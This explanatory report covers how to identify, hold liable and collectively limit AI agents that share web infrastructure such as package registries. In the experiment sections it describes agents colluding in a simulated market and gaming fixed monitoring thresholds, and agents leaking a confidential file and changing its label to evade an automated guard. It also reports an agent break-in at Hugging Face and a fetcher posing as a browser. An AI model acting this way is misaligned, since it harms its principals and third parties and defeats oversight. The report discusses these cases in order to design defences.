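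In the meantime, sites can use a Hashed User ID. A hash is a string of characters that a formula computes from other data, such as a username. The same username always gives the same string, so a site can recognise a returning account without seeing the name. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) explains that the company's own network generates these IDs and that security staff can use them to investigate and block abuse. The shop in the example could block one account and continue to serve the agent's other 99,999 users, but the ID does not solve the problem of duplicate accounts.

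Cloudflare also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, including the IETF. Rijo points out that Cloudflare has not named the members. This matters because the scheme can work across the web only if the companies that run the agents agree to pass on information about their users, which they may prefer to keep to themselves. Cloudflare sells its services to websites, and by its own account nearly all 14 problems on its list harm websites.

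### False names and stolen keys

An obvious objection is that bad actors will lie about who they are. Cloudflare's 2025 proposal says that the user-agent line is easily spoofed and that agents often use Chrome's name, but it gives no figure for how often this happens. In one measured case, the xAI fetcher that Chen and colleagues tested disguised itself as a browser rather than as another bot. A signature scheme would not have exposed it, because sites do not expect browsers to sign their requests.

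Signatures make it hard to impersonate an agent that signs, if sites check them properly. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at bad.example and a site stores it. The attacker then sends a request that names agent.example as its source but is signed with the key from bad.example. A site that looks up keys by fingerprint alone will accept the request and attribute it to agent.example, whose owner has no way to notice. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up keys by fingerprint and directory address together.

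Sites find it harder to guard against an agent that takes a new name than against one that uses a false name. Meunier and Major accept that an agent can abandon its address and set up another, because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. If a new domain costs $10 and a site bans it after 1,000 harmful requests, each request costs the attacker one cent. If the site takes 100,000 requests to notice, the cost falls to a hundredth of a cent. Sites can respond by giving unknown signers a low rate limit until they build a good record. This also slows down honest newcomers, which is one reason to want a registry that verifies owners, so that newcomers can start with some trust.

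Thieves can also steal a private key and sign as its owner. The owner can replace the key without changing its directory address, so it keeps its reputation. But sites that stored the old directory may still trust the stolen key. If a site refreshes its copy once a day, the thief may be able to use the key there for almost a day after the owner removes it. Chan and colleagues warn that agent IDs which rely on certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, would inherit the weaknesses of those authorities. Network operators accept similar risks when they use certificates to show who may announce a block of internet addresses.

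### Copies, mergers and delegation

Unlike a driver, an agent can be copied a thousand times within minutes. A site can apply a rate limit to all the copies if they sign from the same address, because it can count their requests together. Finding the copy that misbehaved requires a separate ID for each instance. Banning that instance would achieve little if its deployer could start an identical one under a new ID, so the ID has to lead back to a party that stays the same when the agent is copied.

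Accountability is less clear when agents are merged. If a company combines the memories of two agents that belonged to different owners, the new agent may act on a harmful instruction that only one of the original agents had received. A registry could make the company responsible for the new agent from the date of the merger. An investigator would also need records of both original agents to find where the instruction came from.

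Delegation is already common. An assistant asked to plan a trip may hand the flight to one agent and the payment to another. The airline sees only the last agent in the chain. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents so that no single part looks harmful. An ID could link each sub-agent to the agent that created it. The access tokens websites now issue cannot do this because each works for only one service.

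Web Bot Auth preserves part of the chain. A request can carry several signatures, and a later signature can cover an earlier one to show that it was present. Meunier and Major stress that this does not prove anyone authorised the request. Block, the payments company behind Goose, has a fuller method for its internal systems. For each request, a service can see the user, the software acting for that user and the limits of the authority the user gave it. This is easier inside one company, which controls every system in the chain, than between unrelated parties on the web. According to Flanagan, the recent IETF meeting included an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents, so a common standard is probably some way off.

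A service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, so it may not need the whole chain. For example, a hotel might accept proof that an agent is authorized to spend up to $300 from a valid account. But if the guest later disputes the charge, someone will need the records that connect the agent to the account holder.

### What identification costs in privacy

Those records could reveal more than an ordinary browsing history, which might show only that someone visited several airlines' websites. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A record of that instruction would expose the person's health, budget and plans. If each agent carried the same identifier everywhere, different services could combine their records about its user.

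Hashing offers limited protection. If every site hashed email addresses with the same public formula, a person would have the same code at every site, and anyone with a list of addresses could work out whose code it was. Adding a different secret at each site would prevent both problems. Chan and colleagues also worry that less anonymity would deter whistleblowers and that attackers would learn from leaked records which agents are worth targeting. They conclude that identity binding will not suit every use of agents.

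Anonymous credentials can reduce the conflict by letting a person prove something, such as having a verified account, without revealing who they are. In one common design, the user's device creates a random number and disguises it. An issuer that knows the user signs the disguised number, and the device removes the disguise. This leaves a token with a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. A website can check the signature and reject reused tokens, but it cannot tell from the token whose it is, even if it works with the issuer. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* describes Privacy Pass, a system of this type.

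Such tokens could support rate limits for agents. If an issuer gives each person 50 tokens a day and a site asks for one per request, nobody can send more than 50 requests a day, however many agents they run. The limit fails if the issuer mistakes one person for many, so somebody has to verify that each recipient is a different person. Galilee and colleagues suggest leaving this to websites that already know their users from logins or past purchases. These websites could then issue Private Access Control Tokens. TechRadar reports that the system, known as PACT, is meant to admit legitimate agents as well as people.

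PC Gamer also relays a warning that "what gets proven can expand" once the infrastructure exists. Sites might first ask visitors to prove they are real people and later require an account with a particular company. People without that account would lose access, even though the tokens were anonymous.

Anonymous tokens also give the victim nobody to sue. The private intermediary that Chan and colleagues describe could solve this problem, but it would hold records that thieves and governments might want. It therefore seems sensible to require a name only where the possible harm is large. An agent that reads a public page could show an anonymous token, while one that publishes a package for thousands of organisations to install could have to name a party that can pay for the damage.

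## The case for making developers and deployers pay for harm

If a victim can find out who is behind an agent, a court can make that party pay for the damage, even if no infrastructure operator could have inspected the agent's developer. A package registry can't check how a company on another continent tested its agent, but it can sue the company afterwards, and the prospect of a lawsuit may make the company more careful beforehand. The company can also choose how to be safe, for example by testing more or by capping its agents' requests. Above all, liability turns an externality into the developer's or deployer's own cost. In the earlier example, a batch of requests was worth $1 to its sender and cost other deployers $4.95. A sender who had to pay them the $4.95 would not send it.

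These claims usually fall under tort law, which can apply even when the parties have no contract. Under negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they pay even if they were careful. Under product liability, a company that sells a defective product pays for the injuries the defect causes, usually whether or not it was careless. States already bring such claims against AI companies. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint that includes both negligence and strict liability.

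Negligence is a weaker remedy for overload than strict liability, because the harm comes from the number of requests, and each request may be reasonable. Suppose a developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million outage, and a test that costs $40,000 a year would halve that chance. The test prevents $100,000 of expected damage a year, but a developer who faces no liability gains nothing from it. Under strict liability, the test cuts the developer's expected bill from $200,000 to $100,000, so the developer runs it. Under negligence, the developer also runs the test if a court would call skipping it careless. But it then owes nothing for the remaining 1% risk, so it has no reason to run fewer agents. The economist Steven Shavell set out this difference between the two rules in 1980.

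### Why the penalty has to fall on people

Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and whoever does the work an agent, and they study how principals can control agents they can't fully observe. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies this theory and the law of agency to AI. Employers rely on pay, supervision and the threat of punishment, and Kolt argues that these work less well on AI agents. An AI agent doesn't by default value money or freedom, so bonuses and fines may not change what it does. It often fails because it lacks competence, which no reward can fix. It may also act too fast, and in too many places, for a person to watch. Developers could build agents that care about their own money, but this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve.

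The penalty therefore has to fall on the people and companies behind the agent. Even an agent that serves its user perfectly may harm others, and Kolt criticises the usual goal of aligning one agent with one person for ignoring this harm. For example, an agent that downloads an entire package registry to answer a question a little faster serves its user, even if the download harms everyone else.

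Agency law is an unreliable guide to who should pay. Traditionally, a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how far the principal controls the agent. Kolt quotes a warning by the philosopher Matthew Oliver that companies could then escape liability by controlling their AI agents less. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Under that test, the model developer would usually pay for harm caused by a flaw in the model, while the deployer would pay if it had told an agent to send 60,000 requests a minute.

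A high standard of care can also backfire. Courts hold human specialists to a higher standard than generalists. Kolt warns that if the same applied to AI, rich developers might avoid building specialised agents and leave them to smaller companies that would make them less safe.

### Many small causes

Tort law works best when one known defendant has clearly caused one victim's loss. A victim normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose a registry can handle 10,000 requests a minute, and 50 developers each have agents that together send it 210. The total is 10,500, and the registry fails. If any one developer's agents had sent nothing, the registry would still have received 10,290 requests and failed. Each developer can truthfully say that it made no difference, although any three of them could have prevented the outage if their agents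 had sent no requests.

Courts have ways around this problem. California courts ask whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, though a developer that sent 2% of the traffic could argue that its part was trivial. A federal court in California did act against a small contributor in *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge, which compared prices across auction sites, was sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day, at most 1.53% of the site's total. The judge ordered it to stop, partly because other companies might otherwise do the same and together overwhelm the site. But eBay knew whom to sue, and the order it sought covered future requests. Making a 1.53% contributor pay for an outage that has already happened would be harder.

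### Paying for the missing defendants

Suppose the victim of an outage proves that it lost $10 million and that 50 developers each caused 2% of the loss, or $200,000. The victim finds only 20 who can pay. If each developer owes only its own share, the victim recovers $4 million and bears the other $6 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can demand the full $10 million from any of the developers, so it recovers the whole loss. If the 20 split the bill equally, each pays $500,000.

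How they split the bill affects their incentives. Suppose one of the 20 had halved the harm it caused, which would have reduced the total damage to $9.9 million:

| Rule | Victim recovers from the original outage | Each of the 20 pays | One developer's saving from halving its harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $4 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint and several, split equally | $10 million | $500,000 | $5,000 |
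| Joint and several, split by contribution | $10 million | $500,000 | About $246,000 |

The developer's improvement prevents $100,000 of harm. Under the own-share rule, the developer saves exactly that amount. If the 20 developers split the bill equally, it saves almost nothing, because the other 19 get most of the benefit. If they split the bill by contribution, it saves more than twice that amount. That strongly encourages care, but charging developers far more than the harm they cause might also drive useful agents off the service.

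Both rules reward developers for being hard to find. Hiding saves a developer $200,000 under the own-share rule and $500,000 under joint and several liability. But joint and several liability also gives the developers who can be sued an incentive to demand that everyone else identify their agents. Under the own-share rule, the victim has that incentive, because it bears the missing $6 million. If the victim is the registry, this may be better, since a registry, unlike a rival developer, can refuse anonymous agents.

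California uses both rules. Under a 1986 ballot measure, defendants at fault for the same injury are jointly liable for economic losses, such as repair bills, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses, such as pain. The costs of an outage are almost all economic, so joint liability would normally apply to whatever the victim can recover.

A victim may also know that somebody's agent poisoned a package but not whose. The California Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had given pregnant women a drug called DES, which caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. Judith Sindell could not tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills her mother took. The court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would be liable in proportion to its market share unless it proved that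 it could not have made the pills. The court later confirmed that each company owes only its own share, so a plaintiff cannot recover the shares of companies missing from the suit. If the 20 developers had 40% of the market, the victim would again recover $4 million.

Market-share liability is a poor fit for AI agents. DES pills shared a formula, so a company's market share was a fair estimate of its share of the harm, but some agents are much safer than others. Suppose agents cause ten untraceable breaches a year, each costing $1 million, and a developer with 30% of the market is responsible for one of them. Based on its market share, the developer would pay $3 million. If it prevented its own breach, it would still pay $2.7 million, so it would save only $300,000 by preventing $1 million of harm. American courts have also mostly refused to extend *Sindell*, the DES case, to other products.

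### Lost business and empty pockets

Even a victim who can identify every cause may recover little. In many jurisdictions, courts do not award damages for negligence that costs people money without injuring them or damaging their property. The standard English example is *Spartan Steel v Martin*, a case from the 1970s in which workmen cut the power cable to a factory. The factory's owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches while the power was off. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2019, when businesses sued over customers they had lost after a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes.

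One reason for this rule is that a single cable can serve thousands of businesses, and judges fear claims with no natural limit. Another is that some lost business moves to competitors. A customer who finds one shop closed may buy from another, so society loses less than the shop does.

Many outages cause this kind of loss. Suppose $500,000 of the $10 million outage was physical damage to the registry's equipment and the rest was business that companies lost while the registry was down. If only the physical damage is recoverable, the 20 developers pay $25,000 each under joint and several liability, instead of the $500,000 each would pay if the full loss were recoverable. In this case, the rule on economic loss matters more to the victims than the rule for dividing liability among the developers.

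Contracts can partly solve this problem. A registry could admit agents only if their deployers agree to pay for any business the registry loses because of those agents. That would not protect the companies that rely on the registry, because they have no contract with the deployers.

Some developers also cannot afford to pay for the harm they cause. The $40,000 test discussed earlier would halve a 2% chance of a $10 million outage. If the developer has only $200,000 to lose, the test reduces its expected payments from $4,000 to $2,000, so it has no financial reason to run the test.

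### The law in California

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence that they did not cause the harm, that it was not foreseeable, or that someone else was at fault. Each of the 50 developers in the outage example could therefore still blame the other 49. The state's general negligence rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out in its analysis of the bill, also still requires a lack of "ordinary care or skill".

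Having to show that harm was foreseeable could be a serious obstacle for victims. Kolt questions whether this requirement suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict, since the makers of the least predictable agents would have the best defence.

Foreseeability is also central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that the attack was entirely foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also makes the externality argument that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

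However, the state is suing under California's unfair competition law and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, rather than for the damage to Hugging Face. The state therefore doesn't have to add up each victim's losses, but any victim who wants compensation may have to sue separately. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

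The case is at an early stage, with no ruling reported by early December. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta described the suit in his newsletter on 22 November. Whatever the outcome, it will be a limited test of liability for shared infrastructure, because the state is suing one rich defendant that has already acknowledged the incident. A dispute among 50 small developers would be much harder to resolve. Another suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names five AI companies, but the four nonprofits behind it are also seeking an injunction rather than compensation.

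### The law in Europe

The European Union has had common product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but this liability will not cover lost money. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

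The directive also covers damage to private property and data. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them. But only individuals can claim, so companies that lost $10 million in sales because of a registry outage could not recover it under the directive. The directive also excludes property used only for business, and it doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

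A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for cases in which someone was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

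Recent incidents have revived the debate. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. One question is who should pay when an AI system causes harm during testing. Product liability covers products that companies have put on the market, but the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on experimental models. New rules may be hard to pass, though. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups supporting the Commission's president disagree about them.

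### Tracing harm through a chain of agents

AB 316 and the EU's AI rules work best when one developer supplies an agent to one deployer. Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that agents no longer fit this model because they pass work to agents from other companies. Suppose Company X's agent asks Company Y's agent to find the latest version of a package. Y's agent then asks Company Z's agent to download every version, and Z's agent overloads the registry. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI but does not settle which of them should pay. Existing rules on defective components do not help much because they assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas these agents chose one another while they worked.

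Srinivasan would require a log entry each time one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In the example, the registry can see only Z's agent, but the log would show that Y's agent turned a request for one version into a request for all of them. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity. Srinivasan points out that standards for recording agents' actions already exist, but that no law requires anyone to use them.

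Legislators would still have to decide how to divide the damages. Srinivasan suggests joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, or a presumption that the developer of the agent that coordinated the work is mainly responsible. Under the presumption, X would pay unless it could show that Y was to blame. This would give X a reason to keep good logs and avoid careless partners. The registry would also know which company to sue, though X might be a start-up with no money.

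Hand-off logs help when agents pass work along a chain, but they do little when many agents cause harm together without exchanging work. The 50 developers in the outage example never passed work to one another, so no log connects them. To divide the damages among them, a court would need the registry's traffic records and a way to tell whose agents sent each request.

### What insurers will cover

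Insurance can help when a developer could not pay for the harm on its own. An insurer that covered the developer with only $200,000 to lose would have to charge for the full risk of a $10 million outage. The premium, before the insurer's own costs, would be about $200,000 a year without the $40,000 test and $100,000 with it, so running the test would save the developer money. But a developer with so little to lose would probably not buy the policy unless a law or an infrastructure operator required it.

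Some insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims involving AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Some specialist insurance is available. In 2025, for example, Armilla began selling policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover legal claims against companies whose AI tools perform worse than they should.

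Insurers are especially worried about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that led to 10,000 losses. Suppose an insurer covers the 100 developers from the earlier breach example, and each breach leads to a $1 million claim. If the breaches are independent, yearly claims will exceed $5 million less than once in a thousand years, so the insurer can keep a modest reserve. If a single flaw in a common model would cause all the breaches together, the average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer owes $100 million about once a century. It would have to charge far more for that risk or exclude it, and if it excluded it, victims would depend on whatever the model developer could pay.

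## The case for common limits and rules that bind everyone

An operator's defences protect only its own service, and lawsuits come after the damage. A site that turns agents away may also push their traffic to another site. Suppose two similar sites can each handle 10,000 requests a minute, and 100 deployers each send 120 requests a minute to each site. If only one site limits each deployer to 90, the excess may go to the other site and raise its load to 15,000. If both enforce the limit, each accepts only 9,000, which it can handle. Some people therefore argue that certain rules have to apply to every agent, whichever service it visits and whoever built it.

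They disagree about who should make the rules. A public authority can bind companies that would never volunteer. It can also require precautions that are worth more to society than to the company taking them, such as the $50,000 checks that would save a package registry's users $1 million. The people who share the infrastructure could instead make the rules themselves, since they know more about how it works and where it fails.

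### Rules that users make for themselves

The case for self-government owes most to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied pastures, forests and irrigation systems whose users had set their own limits. Some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries. The biologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that herders who share a pasture will ruin it, because each gets the full benefit of an extra animal but bears only part of the harm from the extra grazing. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that Hardin was describing open access, where nobody limits use.

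She identified eight design principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share, and four of them matter most for agents. One is clear boundaries, meaning that everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it. A package registry open to anyone's agent has no such boundary. The registry could create one by limiting access to deployers it can identify, which would work better than limiting access to particular agents, because agents are easy to copy.

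Someone also has to monitor how much each user takes. In the long-lasting cases Ostrom studied, the monitors were users themselves or answered to them. When farmers take turns with irrigation water, the next farmer in line has a strong reason to notice if the current one runs past their turn. Deployers can't watch one another like this because only the registry receives everyone's requests. It would have to publish each deployer's use or let an auditor check it.

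Ostrom also found graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or serious violations. A registry might send a warning, then halve a deployer's limit for a day, and suspend the deployer only if the problem continued. A mild first step suits agents because a bug sometimes causes the excessive traffic. But Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that sanctions are harder to enforce when operators can copy agents, replace them or change their identities, and would therefore hold an identifiable person or organisation accountable for each agent.

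Finally, large systems need nested levels of rules. Each registry could set its own limits, a group of registries could warn one another about deployers who break those limits, and a national authority could handle emergencies that affect all the registries. Ostrom's other four principles are that rules fit local conditions, that users can help change the rules, that disputes are cheap to settle, and that governments respect the users' right to organise.

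Self-government seems more promising among companies whose agents use a registry every day than among everyone who can reach it. Farmers on the same canal know one another and will need the water next year, but a deployer may use a registry only once, and an attacker has no stake in its survival. Törnberg treats principles from human institutions as a starting point that researchers still need to test on agents.

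### Caps, registration, monitoring and halts

Public authorities and groups of users could both use the main instruments that people have proposed for agents:

| Instrument | Who could run it | What they would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Total cap with individual allowances | A group of operators or a regulator | The services' safe capacity and each deployer's use |
| Registration before high-risk access | A regulator or an industry body that operators recognise | Who answers for the agent, what it can do and whether it passed any required tests |
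| Pooled monitoring | An independent body that receives data from many companies | Incidents and patterns of activity across services |
| Emergency halts | Each operator for its own service, and a coordinating body for wider halts | Sudden changes in traffic, transactions or errors |

A total cap has to be close to what the service can handle. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) models agents that share a supply with a fixed capacity in each round. Demand above that capacity overloads the system, and demand below it wastes some of the supply. Dividing the cap equally can also be wasteful, because some deployers need their requests more than others.

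Letting companies trade their allowances can fix this. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes tradable allowances for the computing operations that AI companies perform, though not for their use of shared services. If a company has an allowance of F, uses x and sells y, then x + y may not exceed F. A company that buys allowances has a negative y, so it can use more than F. The same rule would work for requests. Suppose two deployers may each send 90 requests a minute, and dropping a request costs the first 1 cent and the second 5 cents. If the first sells the second 20 requests a minute for 3 cents each, each gains 40 cents a minute, and their combined limit stays at 180 requests a minute.

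Telling agents their limit can lead them to ask for more. In an experiment from Abdullah X's *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and none could get more than 30. When self-interested agents that needed less than 30 did not know the limit, none of their 256 requests was for exactly 30. When they knew it, seven were. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed brought the number back to zero.

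Agents would have to be registered before they could do anything especially risky. For example, any agent might be allowed to download packages, but only registered agents could publish them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* announces a 2026 memo, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, that calls for standardised agent IDs and registries of models. Unlike Dyson's voluntary .agent registry, compulsory registration would also cover deployers who would rather stay out, although keys could still be stolen.

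Pooled monitoring can reveal problems that no single company would notice. If an attacker's agents try 50 stolen passwords at each of 1,000 shops, each shop sees only 50 failed logins, but together they see 50,000. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations sharing an environment should have to report incidents and contribute data to common monitoring. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes monitors that are separate systems with no stake in the agents' success. They watch prices, bids and resource use, and can impose rate limits or call in a person. But no platform sits between all the agents on the open internet, so somebody would have to build the monitoring system and persuade companies to send it data.

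Tomašev and colleagues propose emergency halts for AI agents, modeled on those used by stock exchanges. American exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, pause again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. Under the proposal, a mild response would raise charges or impose rate limits on the fastest agents, and the most severe would pause all non-essential agent activity. Triggers could include a jump in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of a resource. Activity would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

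In the simulations in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), existing exchange pauses missed crashes caused by AI trading agents, and controls on the agents themselves worked better. One control stopped an agent from trading after it had lost 3% of a full position, and another was a fast automatic check outside the language model. With a sensitive threshold of three standard deviations, the check halted a group of 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times in an average calm hour. At five standard deviations, it halted them 0.2 times but gave less protection. The operator of a package registry would also have to weigh protection against false halts, since a false halt there could leave thousands of companies unable to install software.

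Reid and colleagues would keep the thresholds secret so that agents can't game them. China's experience supports this. Its stock exchanges introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and dropped them within a week, after the regulator concluded that investors were rushing to sell before trading stopped. But secret thresholds make it harder for users to check that whoever runs the system treats everyone alike. An independent auditor could see the thresholds and check this on users' behalf.

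A halt gives people time to respond but does not repair a flaw that many agents share. In the models in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), dividing agents into separate groups affects how far a failure spreads, but the underlying risk from a common model falls only if someone prevents the failure or ends the agents' common exposure to it. Halting agents across several services would also require cooperation that does not yet exist. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wide halt.

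### An experiment with enforced rules

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that agents should be controlled through outside rules as well as training. Agents that seem safe when tested alone may learn to collude when they interact, and written instructions may not stop them if they benefit from colluding. The paper proposes using monitoring, rewards and penalties to make compliance the better option for agents.

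Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, tested this in a simulated Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two AI agents each ran a firm and could sell the same two products. They saw past prices and output but could not talk to each other. They could still collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product.

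The earlier study that they set out to replicate shows why collusion is tempting. Each product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the total output of that product. Suppose each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. If each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given what the other produces, both products sell for $63.33 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and sets output as a monopolist would, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Collusion thus earns each firm about $356 more a round.

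Enforcement deters collusion if

pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that the enforcers detect collusion and act on it, S is the expected penalty if they do, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If p is one half, the penalty has to be at least $711. The lowest fine in the experiment was 35% of a round's profit, or $630 on a profit of $1,800, which would be too little. The next was 75%, or $1,350, which would be enough.

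Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written ban. In the third, a separate program monitored them for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines, then temporary suspensions. A firm could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. The agents used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs.

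| Result | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforcement reduced the average score for all six pairings, while the written ban made collusion worse between two GPT-5 Mini agents. The threat of punishment alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

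The result is encouraging, but the setting made enforcement easy. The program could see all output, and a firm could not escape a fine by returning under a new name. If the chance of detection fell from one half to one in 20, the necessary penalty would rise from $711 to about $7,100, almost four rounds of profit from collusion. The program also used the same signs of collusion as the experiment, market concentration and specialisation. Agents might learn to avoid those signs while keeping prices high by other means, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite such gaming.

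Written rules can also work better than they did here. In another experiment, Abdullah X gave agents a confidential file and a reward for sending it to an outside specialist without permission. With no rule, agents sent the file in 46 of 384 runs. A brief rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one that closed the obvious loopholes reduced it to zero. An automatic guard that checked the file's current label failed 22 times because agents could change the label first, while one that checked the original restriction never failed. Enforcement can therefore work less well than a well-written rule if it relies on records that agents can alter.

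### What governments have done so far

Most government work on groups of agents is advice. In an August 2026 report commissioned by the Australian government, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers. Under "singular governance", one organisation controls every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations accept common rules, as sellers in an online marketplace do. In "open environments", agents deal with strangers on the public internet and no central authority governs them all.

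Common limits are easiest to introduce in the federated tier, because a marketplace can exclude anyone who refuses to follow them. In open environments, common standards bind only those who choose to adopt them. The Australian report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any course of action.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary and mainly concerns each organisation's own agents, so it would not stop 100 careful deployers from overloading a registry together.

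The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary too, although a law or contract can require companies to follow them. The memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation and Brookings has no legal force either. Besides identification, it calls for tests of how agents interact, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, incident reporting, and incentives such as liability and insurance.

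The European Union has binding rules, but they apply to model providers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, including the risk that people will use agents for cyberattacks. External evaluations take place only at set intervals, so they may not catch misuse that develops gradually. Article 55 applies to each provider separately and sets no limit on what all their agents together may do to a shared service.

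### Whether regulators know enough

One objection to common limits is that nobody has the data to set them sensibly. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, concludes that each sector still needs models to identify when agent activity becomes a systemic risk. *Governing Hyperobjects* goes further and argues that AI is too widely distributed for regulators to see as a whole. It favours self-government in Ostrom's tradition, with some of the rules built into software. But users who set their own limits would need much the same measurements as a regulator, although they would have an advantage because operators already hold some of the data.

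The data needed to set a limit that prevents overload may be fairly simple. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that whether more sophisticated agents make overload worse depends on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, which people can know before releasing any agents. This ratio is easier to know for a fixed fleet of devices than on the open internet, where the number of agents can change at any time, but an operator can at least measure its own capacity and traffic. Limits are harder to set for poisoned packages, because no number of them is safe.

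A regulator could therefore start with registration and incident reports, and set limits only where the resulting data show a need. However, serious harm may happen before the regulator sets any limits.

### Whether the rules favour large companies

Rules can also protect companies that are already large. A required $50,000 test costs 50 cents per customer for a company with 100,000 customers, but $50 per customer for one with 1,000. Allowances based on past use are worse for newcomers. If the cap is 10,000 requests and a few companies sent 80% of last year's traffic, they get 8,000, while a company that starts this year gets none. Törnberg raises a related concern that, in scientific publishing by AI agents, giving authority to those with the best records could concentrate power among established reviewers.

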